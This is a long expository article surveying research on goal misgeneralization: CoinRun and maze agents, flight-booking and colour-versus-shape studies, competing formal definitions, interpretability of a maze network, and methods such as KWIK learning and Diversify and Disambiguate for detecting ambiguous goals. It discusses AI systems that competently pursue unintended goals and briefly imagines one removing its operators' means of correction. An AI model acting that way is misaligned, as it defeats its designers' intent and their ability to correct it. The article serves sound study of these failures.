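*r* = max(10⁻⁶, 0.3 × log(1 + *n*) / log 11).

*r* is about 22% with five trees left, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The best policy is to leave most of the trees standing.

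At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always brought more reward, so its experience fit both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Then, without any change by the experimenters, it became skilful enough to cut down every tree, and its reward fell almost to zero for a long time. Eventually a few trees grew back, the agent learned to spare them, and the number of trees settled between six and nine.

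Gwern's point that errors can lead to their own correction holds in this game only because of that one-in-a-million chance. When the researchers set it to zero, the agent still cut down every tree, which left it nothing to learn from.

### An assistant that books flights

Any goal these agents have is implicit in a trained network. Shah and colleagues also give a hypothetical example in which the goal is explicit, as it was in Soares's machine. An assistant watches Alice book flights and looks for weights that would explain her choices. Her real weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night.

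In one list, Alice has three options:

- a non-stop night flight that costs 7 and scores −10
- a night flight with one stop that costs 4 and scores −12
- a day flight with one stop that costs 8 and scores −13

Alice takes the non-stop flight. If the assistant tries weights of +1, −5 and +2, which mean that Alice *likes* paying more and flying at night, the same three flights score 9, 1 and 3, so it also predicts the non-stop flight. A second list is no evidence against these weights, because its only non-stop flight is again a night flight.

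Alice's choices thus don't show whether she tolerates expensive night flights or enjoys them. The distribution shifts when she is offered a different selection of flights, and the assistant then picks the one she would like least. This result follows from arithmetic, so no experiment was needed. Of the examples from 2021 and 2022, this one is the closest to the 2015 value learner, because both have labelled choices, a separate rating and a search for the highest-rated option. It also shows that the problem can occur without a neural network.

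### Would another agent have learned the same goal?

Shah and colleagues warn that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples provide little evidence about how likely such failures are in practice. The same is true of the four games. Researchers have to train many agents to learn more about what determines which goal an agent adopts when two goals fit its training, and the maze with the coloured shapes was well suited to this.

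Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them over more than 10 million episodes. They found two flaws in the original comparison. Shrinking the picture to 64 pixels made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time, and the yellow of the line differed slightly from the yellow of the gem. They drew new objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends, which cut the training time from 40 hours to 40 minutes. The first agent they trained still chose the yellow gem over the red line, so the flaws don't account for the original result.

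They then trained 100 agents identically except for the random seed, which also determined the training levels. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference and were just as competent. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, and others still chose the gem.

The explanation probably lies in how computers store colour. The agent receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using only the green grid. A red line on a black background doesn't appear in that grid, so this agent detects only the gem and goes to it. It may choose the gem because it can't detect the line, rather than because it prefers colour to shape. An agent that relies on the red grid can't detect a green line for the same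 reason.

To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained a new set of agents on black backgrounds and had them choose between a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly. Those that favoured green also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, and this accounted for 56% of the variation between agents, less than the researchers had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

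The 2022 experimenters thought the agents could have learned either of two goals from training, "yellow" or "line". At least two more were available to the agents, "bright in the red grid" and "bright in the green grid", which no person would have thought of by looking at the screen. This is a clear example of the human-centred blind spots that Soares had suspected. It also complicates the idea of asking the designers which goal they meant, because they would first need to understand the goals they were choosing between.

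Of 512 agents that had learned to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A researcher who trained one agent, or even ten, would almost certainly miss this preference.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, came to the opposite conclusion, that shape generally mattered more than colour. Their agents learned to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring in small mazes. The researchers then put two objects in each maze, often with colours or shapes that the agent had never seen as a target, and counted which one it reached first. They tested 108 agents and 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes for each pair.

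The objects, picture size and mazes all differ from those of 2022, so this isn't an exact repeat. But it does mean that "agents generalize by colour" was true only of one set-up. Which feature an agent follows seems to depend on how easily the network picks it out. In these mazes, agents favoured crosses most and the colour black least.

The choices were also fairly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, with the chance of choosing *A* over *B* depending only on the difference between the two objects' scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent would favour in about 90% of the rest. Training had rewarded these agents only for reaching one target at a time, so nothing had pushed them to choose consistently between objects they had never had to compare. The result supports saying that the agents have goals, at least in a thin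 sense, because a short list of scores predicts many choices.

Of the 108 agents, 96 learned to reach one object and then, in a second stage, another. After the second stage, these agents still preferred the first target's features to some extent, even when the second target didn't share them. When the two targets shared a feature, such as being red, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the second target's new features. Swapping the order of the stages could significantly change what an agent ended up pursuing. Both orders contain the same two tasks with the same correct rewards, so even a complete list of the training examples would not be enough to predict an agent's goal.

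## What exactly counts as goal misgeneralization?

The failures of 2021 and 2022 range from a game agent that runs past a coin to a language model that asks for the value of 6. Two definitions from 2022 were meant to capture what such cases have in common. Both describe a system that does badly at the intended goal while competently doing something else. But their tests for competence differ, so some cases, including the tank classifier, meet only one of the definitions.

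### Agent or device?

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines the term for agents trained by reward. Designers train an agent to maximize a reward *R*, and then something in its environment changes. The agent's goal has misgeneralized if it still acts capably but now earns little *R* because it appears to optimize a different reward, *R*′.

We need a test for "appears", and Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) had already proposed one in *Agents and Devices*. They started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain a thing by its mechanics or by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so Newton's laws are the simpler explanation. For a thermostat, "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.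 The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its parameters.

Orseau and colleagues turned this into a calculation. A *device* follows a fixed rule from what it observes to what it does. An *agent* mostly takes the best available action towards some goal. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what a system observed and did. We average the probability of τ over all the rules *d* under consideration, and separately over all the goals *R*, with weights η for how plausible each one was beforehand:

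*p*_dev(τ) = Σ_d η(*d*) *p*(τ | *d*)

*p*_agt(τ) = Σ_R η(*R*) *p*(τ | *R*)

Langosco and colleagues then say that a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if, in the new environment, its reward is low and *p*_agt(τ) is greater than *p*_dev(τ) on average over the trajectories it produces.

To compare the two explanations, suppose a walker in a maze takes 20 steps along the only route to one of 400 open squares. Any square could be the goal, so each gets a weight of 1/400. The agent formula, which allows for an unknown error rate, gives 20 best moves in a row a probability of 1/21. So *p*_agt is at least 1/400 × 1/21, or 1 in 8,400. A device has no destination, and its rule can depend only on its last move and the kind of square ahead. Suppose that eight times during the walk, the walker has just stepped up and has open floor ahead. It continues up four times and turns right the other four.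 No such rule can predict which it will do, so the device formula gives those eight moves a probability of 1 in 11,550. The other twelve moves can only lower that, so the goal explains the walk better.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method by steering a triangle around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the calculation favoured an agent over a device by more than 900 to one. It still favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When the triangle ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, the calculation strongly favoured a device.

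The triangle that turns at walls complicates the CoinRun example. If the CoinRun agent learned little more than to press right and avoid obstacles, a short fixed rule might explain its behaviour about as well as a goal would. Which explanation is better depends on which rules and goals the observer considers and how plausible each seemed at the start. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the resulting probability subjective.

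### A test on constructed paths

Langosco and colleagues tested their definition on a 20-by-20 grid. They compared four kinds of path and calculated the negative logarithm of each probability, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

| Path | As an agent | As a device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, shortest route to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, shortest route to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
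| Unfamiliar start, random moves | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, shortest route to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second path is goal misgeneralization, the third is a capability failure, and the fourth is what the designers want. The calculation distinguishes the second path from the third but not from the fourth, since the second and fourth both head efficiently for a particular square, so the definition also requires low reward.

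The researchers constructed these paths themselves rather than taking them from a trained network, and modelled the second on what their maze agents had done. The test therefore shows that the formula gives sensible answers in clear cases, but not that the CoinRun or maze agents meet the definition. The researchers say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that it is generally hard to choose useful weights for the possible goals, so they had to judge the agents in the games by watching them.

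The test also doesn't account for agents that switch goals. When Orseau and colleagues made their triangle head for one balloon and then turn towards another, the path counted as an agent's only if the calculation allowed for switching goals. Otherwise, a fixed rule explained the path better. Langosco and colleagues did not allow for switching, so an agent that changed its target halfway could fail their test even though it was acting purposefully.

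### Capable of the intended task

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition for any learning system, with or without reward. They write *s* for the scoring function that training uses to choose among possible models. They then define two terms:

- A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if someone could quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a model from scratch. Tuning might mean a better prompt or a little extra training.
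- A model's behaviour is *consistent with* the goal of doing a task in some setting if the model already does it well there, without tuning.

Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, given by *s*, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The chosen examples also had to show good behaviour in the training setting, skills that visibly carried over to the test setting, and a near-optimal score on a non-trivial task.

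Langosco and colleagues don't require that the system be capable of the intended goal. Shah and colleagues do, and they illustrate the requirement with their flight-booking assistant. Changing its three weights could make it pick the most expensive flight, but no change to them could make it pick the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature that counts daytime flights. If Alice had wanted that trip, it would have been a capability failure.

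The two definitions can classify a real agent differently. Some of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to find yellow lines probably couldn't detect a red line, and went to the yellow gem instead. If the designers wanted lines, such an agent's goal misgeneralized under the first definition, because it headed competently for the gem and missed the reward. Under the second, whether its goal misgeneralized or it just lacked a capability depends on how quickly further training would teach it to reach red lines, which choices between two objects don't measure. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional and hope for a better one.

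Their other requirement, that the behaviour fit some other goal, needs the word "non-trivial" because every system's behaviour fits the goal of doing whatever it does. In the game with monsters, where the agent ended up between two goals, Shah and colleagues list its goal as collecting apples and shields. The description is fair, but an observer would arrive at it only after watching the agent. The weights η in the other definition guard against this, because an observer has to say how plausible a goal is before seeing the behaviour.

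### What does "correct" mean?

Shah and colleagues subtitled their paper "Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals". A "correct specification" could mean one whose rule would give the right answer in every situation, or just one that gave the right feedback during training.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses the first sense for CoinRun, where the agent receives a reward if and only if it collects the coin. Shah and colleagues rely mainly on the second. They describe a model that received correct feedback during training, and attribute its failure to that feedback being "underspecified", meaning several goals fit it. They doubted the InstructGPT case because human raters might have preferred harmful answers during training. Gopher had no reward rule, only ten worked examples and an instruction.

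Only the second sense affects what the agent learns. Suppose CoinRun's programmers had written "give 10 points for reaching the spot at the right-hand end" instead of "give 10 points for touching the coin". The coin is always at that spot in training, so both versions would give the same rewards in every training level. With the same random seed, they would produce the same network, which would run past a misplaced coin.

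Langosco and colleagues distinguish misspecification, where the model's unintended behavior scores highly on the reward function, from goal misgeneralization, where it scores poorly. The original code gives the run past the coin a reward of zero, while the altered code gives it 10. The same behavior by the same network therefore counts as goal misgeneralization under the original code and misspecification under the altered code, even though the line that differs had no effect on training.

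If correct feedback on the training cases is enough, the tank classifier qualifies, because every photograph had the right label. Shah and colleagues list several image classifiers as cases of goal misgeneralization. One was meant to recognize malignant skin lesions but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. Another was meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but was more likely to predict it for images from hospitals with sicker patients. They describe the unintended goals as detecting rulers and detecting the hospital. If the tank story were true, a classifier that detects sunshine instead of tanks would belong on the same list.

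Soares's hypothetical animatronics case also qualifies. The programmers rated every training case correctly, and the system then plans competently for a world full of smiling machines. It is probably also capable of serving the intended goal, since one low rating for an animatronic might be enough to redirect it, provided it hadn't already removed the means of correction. Hibbard's original proposal doesn't qualify, because it told the system to pursue signs of happiness.

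Under the definition in terms of agents and devices, by contrast, the tank classifier doesn't count, because it takes no actions in an environment and so has no trajectory to explain. Langosco and colleagues say that goals and capabilities are hard to separate in supervised learning, and they chose reinforcement learning partly because it allows a formal distinction. The system that builds animatronics does act, so it would count under both definitions.

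### Is the fault in the data or the learner?

Soares described the missing animatronic as a gap in the training set. The 2022 papers describe the same kind of situation as a model generalizing wrongly from correct feedback. One could argue that the new name only shifts the blame from the designers to the model, because "correct specification" covers only the cases somebody included, and failures on the cases nobody included count as the model's mistakes.

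The remedies partly support the argument. Experimenters mostly fixed the CoinRun agents' failure by changing the training data, moving the coin in a few levels. The formal account in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also attributes the proxy goal to the data, specifically to incomplete coverage of situations during training.

Its first theorem makes this precise. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the intended and proxy goals call for different behaviour in a share α of the training levels. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average loss is at most α. In practice, training only finds a policy whose average score is within some small margin ε of the best, so it can settle on the proxy if α is no larger than ε.

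The theorem establishes only what can happen and leaves out the learner's preference for some rules over others. That omission is the best reason to attribute part of the fault to the learner. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents later made different choices, although the designers had set them all the same task. Brown and Young's agents could end up with different goals depending on the order of the same two tasks. Langosco and colleagues combine the two causes. In their account, the training levels leave the reward underspecified, and the agent fails if its inductive bias doesn't match what the designers intended.

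Some gaps in training data are also hard to call defects. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange Alice's meetings with friends in restaurants. Its training data included no pandemic, and almost any real training set has countless other conditions that never varied. A designer could have added an animatronic to Soares's data set, but it seems less reasonable to expect a designer to anticipate everything that might change in the world. Soares would presumably say that this was his point.

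Even if where to put the blame is partly a matter of wording, the distinction affects what engineers should do next. The two versions of CoinRun produce the same network but need different repairs. With the original reward, the designers can keep training on new levels where the coin is elsewhere. With the altered reward, the designers would have to rewrite the reward first, because training on those levels would make the agent run past the coin even more reliably.

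*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies a fix that depends on having the right rule. A policy's *regret* in a level is the best possible score there minus the policy's own score. During training, an adversary searches for levels where the current policy's regret is highest. If an agent ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, its regret is highest in levels where the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary can find the missing cases without anyone having listed them. By the second theorem, a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret will also score within ε of the best possible after the shift. In the experiments, practical versions of the method were more robust than standard training but still sometimes misgeneralized.

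The adversary can only search levels that the simulator can produce, and it needs a reward function that is correct in all of them. The paper assumes such a function but notes that real ones may be misspecified in rare cases. Soares's programmers had only labelled outcomes, so a person would have had to judge each new case. So it matters whether the rule is correct beyond the training cases, even though this doesn't affect what the agent has learned so far.

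The distinction between goals and capabilities also helps in choosing a fix. A better world-model helps a planner that has the right goal, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that it can do harm when the goal is wrong.

The terms are still unsettled. Shah and colleagues treat underspecified feedback as the source of goal misgeneralization and contrast it with misspecification. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that misspecification often results from underspecification, so a missing animatronic could come under either heading.

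### Do these agents have goals?

Shah and colleagues follow Dennett in defining goals by behaviour alone. The main argument for this is practical. An agent that follows a misleading partner around the course loses the same amount of reward whatever is going on inside it. A behavioural definition also applies to systems whose internals nobody knows how to analyse.

Goals in this thin sense can help predict an agent's choices. Brown and Young tried to predict their maze agents' choices from training history alone, without looking inside the networks. They represented each agent by a few numbers that determine its preferences, and simulated how training would change those numbers if each stage pushed the agent towards choosing that stage's target. They tested this model on 298 agents with 190 different training histories. It fitted the agents' choices well and also worked for types of history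 it hadn't been fitted to.

The opposing view is that something inside the system has to function as a goal. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) traces the strong version to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ned Block, who hold that having goals requires internal representations of them. It also cites a warning that large language models are trained to mimic human language, so language that seems to express an intention is weak evidence of one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* takes a broader view. Its "internally-represented goals" can be learned reward models or less explicit representations that have a similar function.

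People who hold this view also argue, on practical grounds, that watching a system's behaviour can't distinguish two goals that lead to the same actions in every situation observed. In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the wall" predicted the same moves until the researchers made the wall permeable. If we knew what inside the network produced its moves, we might be able to tell such goals apart without first having to think of the right test. Shah and colleagues agree that this knowledge would be useful, and suggest it could help designers select models that give good outputs for good reasons.

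### Inside the maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the networks that Langosco's team trained to find cheese. During training, the cheese could be anywhere in a five-by-five region at the top right, so its location varied a little more than it would for an agent that always found the cheese in one corner.

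Mini and colleagues first watched the network in about 5,000 mazes where the route to the cheese diverges from the route to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model used three distances in the maze to predict whether the network would reach the cheese, and it was correct 82.4% of the time. One of the distances was the straight line from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps. Because of the walls, cheese that is close in a straight line can still be many steps away, so the network seems to respond to cheese that is visually close. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context, so it would be too simple to say that it "learned to go to the corner".

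The researchers then looked inside the network. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers called activations. In 11 of these channels, the high values moved with the cheese. To check whether these channels affected behaviour, the researchers replaced their activations with ones recorded in another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

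They could also steer the mouse without retraining the network. Setting one activation out of 32,768 to a large positive value often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze. This control was partial, and it worked less well for squares far from the usual path to the corner. Editing all 11 channels helped slightly, but moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

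This is good evidence that something inside the network corresponds to the cheese and influences where it goes. It is harder to say whether that something is a goal. Any system that goes to cheese has to detect cheese, and a false signal in its detector will send it to the wrong place. Warming a thermostat's sensor changes what the thermostat does, but that doesn't show that the thermostat wants anything. Mini and colleagues report that one of their edits, which subtracts the activations associated with cheese, often has the same effect as stopping the network from perceiving the cheese. Someone who thinks the network has a goal can reply that a network's goal may be little more than the set of things it detects that can steer it.

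The channels represent the cheese, which is the intended goal. The network's tendency to head for the corner is less well understood. The researchers could strengthen it by adding the difference between the network's activations in two versions of a maze, one with a higher top-right point than the other. But subtracting that difference didn't weaken the tendency, and they did not identify channels for the corner.

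### Plans and maps

Later work has found structures closer to what Hubinger and colleagues meant by an optimizer. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent with no built-in planner that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The researchers used probes, simple models trained to extract a given piece of information from a network's activations, and found plans that predicted the long-term effects of the agent's actions. Changing those plans changed what the agent did. The planning resembled a search that runs forwards and backwards at once, and it emerged during training together with the ability to benefit from extra computing time.

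That result weakens the claim that "goal" can only ever be a summary of behaviour, at least for networks of this kind. It doesn't show that the CoinRun agent plans, because Sokoban rewards looking ahead, whereas an agent can do well in CoinRun by reacting to the next obstacle.

The evidence for language models is more tentative. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a model on reaching a goal square on a grid. Probes recovered a rough map from its activations, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. When the model reasoned before moving, the information in its activations shifted from the layout towards the next action. The study concludes that behavioural tests need to be combined with analysis of the model's internals. But a map that marks the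 goal square may only show that the model represents its task, just as the cheese channels may only show that the maze network detects cheese.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* sets a standard that would help separate these possibilities. It studies models during multi-step coding tasks, such as writing a program that sorts a list by splitting it and merging the halves. An ideal agent would commit to a sub-goal like merging the halves, keep it active while working on it, and then move on. The researchers therefore look for an internal signal that represents the coming sub-goal in the abstract, separately from the model's predictions of the next few words of code. For the maze network, the equivalent would be a signal for where the mouse is heading that differs from the signal for where the cheese is, and that points to the corner on runs that end there.

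## Can a learner notice an ambiguous goal and ask?

A learner can ask which of two goals its designers meant only if it keeps track of both. Ordinary training doesn't produce such a learner. It adjusts one set of parameters until the score is high enough, and the finished network generally keeps no record of other rules that would have scored as well. So when Soares called in 2015 for a value learner that notices ambiguities in its data and consults its operators, he was asking for a different kind of learner. In its 2016 agenda, MIRI looked for one in existing research.

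### Keeping more than one hypothesis

A Bayesian classifier assigns probabilities to many settings of its parameters instead of using only one. Taylor and colleagues imagine one that distinguishes American tanks from Soviet ones and has a parameter for how much the light matters. The training pictures would leave the value of that parameter uncertain, so the classifier would be especially uncertain about an American tank in sunshine. But somebody has to include that parameter, and including the right ones is difficult in practice.

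Another method, conformal prediction, gives a set of possible labels for each case, and under certain assumptions the set contains the right label about 95% of the time. An ambiguous picture would usually get more than one label. Taylor and colleagues thought this guarantee was too weak for systems where even one error could be very harmful.

*Active learning* comes closer to what Soares wanted. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the data well enough. While more than one remains, it looks for a case on which they disagree and asks the user to label it. The tank classifier could generate a picture of an American tank on a sunny day or, more realistically, pick one from a large collection of unlabelled photographs. Once the user labels it "American", the learner can discard the hypothesis that American tanks are the ones in dim pictures.

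Most active learning methods assume either that the hypotheses are very simple or that later cases come from a distribution the learner can sample during training. The second assumption excludes the case that matters here, where somebody moves the coin after training.

*KWIK learning*, short for "Knows What It Knows", drops that assumption. It comes from a 2008 paper by Li, Littman and Walsh, and MIRI's written version of Taylor's talk explains it as a game. At the start, someone picks a true hypothesis *h*\* from a set *H* that the learner knows. Cases then arrive one at a time. Each case *x* has a true answer *h*\*(*x*) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a person would label the picture "cat". For each case, the learner has two options:

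- It can give an answer. If the answer is wrong by more than a small margin ε, the learner loses the game.
- It can output ⊥, which means "ambiguous", and then see the label that a person gives.

The learner has to avoid losing without outputting ⊥ too often. It answers only when all the hypotheses that still fit the data agree to within ε. The true hypothesis is one of them, so any answer they share must be close to the truth. When they disagree, the learner asks for the label and uses it to rule out hypotheses.

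### KWIK in CoinRun

Suppose the designers of a CoinRun agent give it two hypotheses about what makes an outcome good, "reach the coin" and "reach the right end". For simplicity, each hypothesis rates an outcome 1 or 0, and people's labels are always correct.

For the first 100,000 levels, the coin is at the right-hand end. Both hypotheses give 1 if the agent touches the coin there and 0 if a monster catches the agent on the way, so the learner answers every time instead of asking.

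In the next level, the coin is on a ledge halfway along. Before moving, the agent considers going straight to the ledge and touching the coin. This outcome scores 1 under "reach the coin" and 0 under "reach the right end", so the learner outputs ⊥. A person labels the outcome 1, and the learner discards "reach the right end" and never has to ask again.

With reliable labels, each ⊥ eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with *N* hypotheses asks at most *N* − 1 questions. The limit is one question for CoinRun and 1,023 for the 1,024 goals about smiling figures. Ten well-chosen questions were enough to identify the right goal among those 1,024, but a KWIK learner can't choose which cases it sees.

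Suppose the intended goal is a smiling figure with all ten further features, and the cases with the fewest features arrive first. The first figure smiles but has none of the ten, so a poor rating eliminates only the goal "smiles". The second smiles and has a brain but nothing else, so a poor rating eliminates only "smiles and has a brain". In this order, the learner never gives a wrong answer, but it asks 1,023 questions, and Soares's programmers would have lost interest long before the end.

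### What KWIK takes for granted

The first of KWIK's two main limits is that efficient algorithms exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as a small finite list or linear rules with few dimensions. A Procgen picture consists of 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, so even a linear rule would have 12,288 weights, and the networks that play these games are not linear.

The other limit is that the method assumes the true hypothesis is in the set, which researchers call *realizability*. Suppose the designers had overlooked the coin and listed "reach the right end" and "reach a tall wall" instead. Under both hypotheses, touching a coin on a ledge would score 0. Because they agree, the learner would answer 0 without asking and lose the game.

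This is a serious problem for Soares's purpose, because KWIK detects disagreements among hypotheses that someone has already supplied, and he was worried about dimensions nobody had thought of. Taylor's own objection in the talk was that a realistic learner can't contain a hypothesis as large as the world it is part of.

Taylor and colleagues point to an attempt to weaken the assumption, "agnostic" KWIK learning, which Szita and Szepesvári proposed in 2011. It tolerates some cases where no hypothesis is correct, but the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even when the hypotheses are linear. If that number doubled with each dimension, 30 dimensions would require about a billion labels.

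Taylor was working on another approach. Let *Q*(*f*) be the probability that the learner initially gives to a labelling rule *f*, and *P*(*f*) the probability that an ideally informed learner would give it. She assumed only that

*Q*(*f*) ≥ *P*(*f*)/*k*

for every rule *f* and some fixed number *k*. If *k* is 100, a rule to which *P* gives 10% must get at least 0.1% from the learner. The aim was for the learner to do almost as well as if it had known *P*. She reported that initial results were somewhat promising in a few settings. This asks for less than realizability, since the learner can be badly wrong about how likely the rules are, but it still can't give zero probability to a rule that *P* considers possible.

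### Acting only on clear cases

A system that can't get an answer might still avoid acting on a doubtful one. This is the purpose of *conservative concepts*, such as a concept of a screwdriver that excludes absurdly tiny ones. Taylor and colleagues add that the concept mustn't be too narrow. If it included only the screwdrivers the system had seen, the system would report that it couldn't make a new one, since it can't copy any of them exactly.

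One of their suggestions is to use an ambiguity detector and count only the cases it classifies as unambiguously positive. In CoinRun, these are outcomes that score 1 under both hypotheses. When the coin is on the ledge, the agent could run to the right end, then come back for the coin. This detour would satisfy either goal, provided that the level lets the agent come back.

A conservative system will reject some good cases. In the talk, Taylor gives the example of a system that refuses some acceptable sandwiches but also avoids calling a toxic one acceptable. The system doesn't learn what the designers meant, so it would keep avoiding ambiguous cases indefinitely unless somebody clarified the goal.

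There is also a technical obstacle to the natural approach, which is to train a classifier on screwdrivers and then make whatever object it recognizes most confidently. Searching for such an object tends to find the classifier's mistakes. In a well-known experiment by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, a classifier labeled a picture of a panda correctly with 57% confidence, but after a tiny change to the picture it answered "gibbon" with 99% confidence. Training on such pictures with correct labels helps only partly, because many models still misclassify other altered pictures. Taylor and colleagues also weren't sure that "conservative concept" is a natural category.

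### Finding a second concept

A learner can ask many questions without noticing the ambiguity. Yudkowsky gave the example of a user who keeps labelling patterns of intermediate brightness and never learns that the classifier has stopped looking for tanks. A CoinRun learner with the concept "reach the right end" could likewise ask whether one step short of the end is close enough, and then two steps. The answers would clarify what counts as reaching the end, but the learner would never ask about the coin.

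He also suggested finding the other concept by blocking the first one. After a classifier has learned brightness, we stop it from using brightness and train it again on the same labels. If it succeeds, the labels fit at least two concepts, and the learner can ask which one the user meant. It is hard to define "another concept", though, because with brightness blocked, the classifier might just learn the amount of blue in the sky.

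*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents a method that does something similar for image and text classifiers. It addresses the problem of underspecification, for which it cites work by D'Amour and colleagues. In its running example, every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier could learn to recognize either the animal or the background.

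The method trains one network with two or more outputs, called heads. Each head has to label the training pictures correctly. The network also sees a second collection of pictures, without labels, from the setting in which people will use it. This collection includes cows on sand and camels on grass. On these pictures, training pushes the heads' answers towards statistical independence by reducing their mutual information,

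Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))],

where *a* is one head's answer, *b* is the other's, and the sum covers all pairs of answers.

Suppose there are 100 unlabelled pictures, 25 for each combination of animal and background. One head classifies by animal and another by background, and each labels 50 pictures "cow". Both label the same 25 pictures "cow", as expected if their answers are independent (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), so their mutual information is zero. It would be log 2, or about 0.69, for two heads that both use the background, and the same for two heads that always give opposite answers. The equal score is deliberate, because a head that reverses another head's answers still uses the same feature.

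In the second stage, the method selects the pictures on which the heads disagree most, a person labels a few of them, and the method keeps the head that gets the most right. This combines Yudkowsky's search for a second concept with active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples a person labels.

Lee and colleagues tested it on a benchmark called Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They removed every training picture of a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. They then measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

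- Their method scored 82.4%.
- An ordinary pair of separately trained networks scored 34.8%.
- The same pair scored 36.0% when a person's labels decided which of the two to use.

The last result shows that asking helps little if both candidates have learned much the same thing. With only four labels from the new setting, the method also did better than two other methods that used 128 for further training.

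The method from Lee and colleagues did not always score best. On CelebA, a benchmark of face photographs, they also tested it with the standard training set, in which the misleading feature does not perfectly predict the label. It scored 55.0% on the worst group, while a rival method reached 81.1% when its developers could tune it for worst-group performance. On tumour images from a hospital absent from training, however, Lee and colleagues' method scored 90.4%, against 86.7% for the best of the five rivals they list.

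Soares's learner had no way to decide whether to ask first about brains, wind or elevation. The new, unlabelled pictures narrow the choice, because only the ambiguities they expose affect the heads' answers. If every new picture still showed a wind below 50 kilometres an hour, the method would have no reason to ask about wind. The shift must therefore have already begun, and somebody must have collected examples of it, but a system that is about to build the first animatronic has no such examples.

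The mixture of new pictures matters too. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) uses a "spurious ratio" to measure how often a misleading rule agrees with the right one, from 1 if they always agree to 0.5 if they are unrelated and 0 if they always disagree. Training the heads to be independent suits a ratio of 0.5. If every cow in the new pictures stood on sand and every camel on grass, the ratio would be 0, and the animal and background heads would disagree on every picture. Their mutual information would then be as high as possible, so training would push the network away from the correct pair of heads.

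### One bit of human feedback

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) claims to have solved the CoinRun problem with an algorithm called ACE, for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation". ACE belongs to Aligned AI, an Oxford company that Armstrong co-founded. The paper describes ACE as using unlabelled data and diversification, citing Lee and colleagues, and states that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had applied diversification to reinforcement learning before.

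Unlike the game papers of 2021 and 2022, the paper also cites Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, under its earlier title. It cites the agenda only for the general aim of aligning AI with human interests, so the citation doesn't show that ACE came from the idea of ambiguity identification.

The ACE agent first learned from ordinary levels which situations brought reward. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly right, and saved the images from the first 50 steps without receiving reward. ACE used these images to produce two candidate reward functions, one for going right and one for getting the coin. The agent could then pursue the average of the two, or show a person one highly rated image for each candidate and ask which was correct. After the person answered, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen candidate, still without reward from the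 game.

The researchers tested each trained agent on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Untrained, moves and jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidates | 65.42% |
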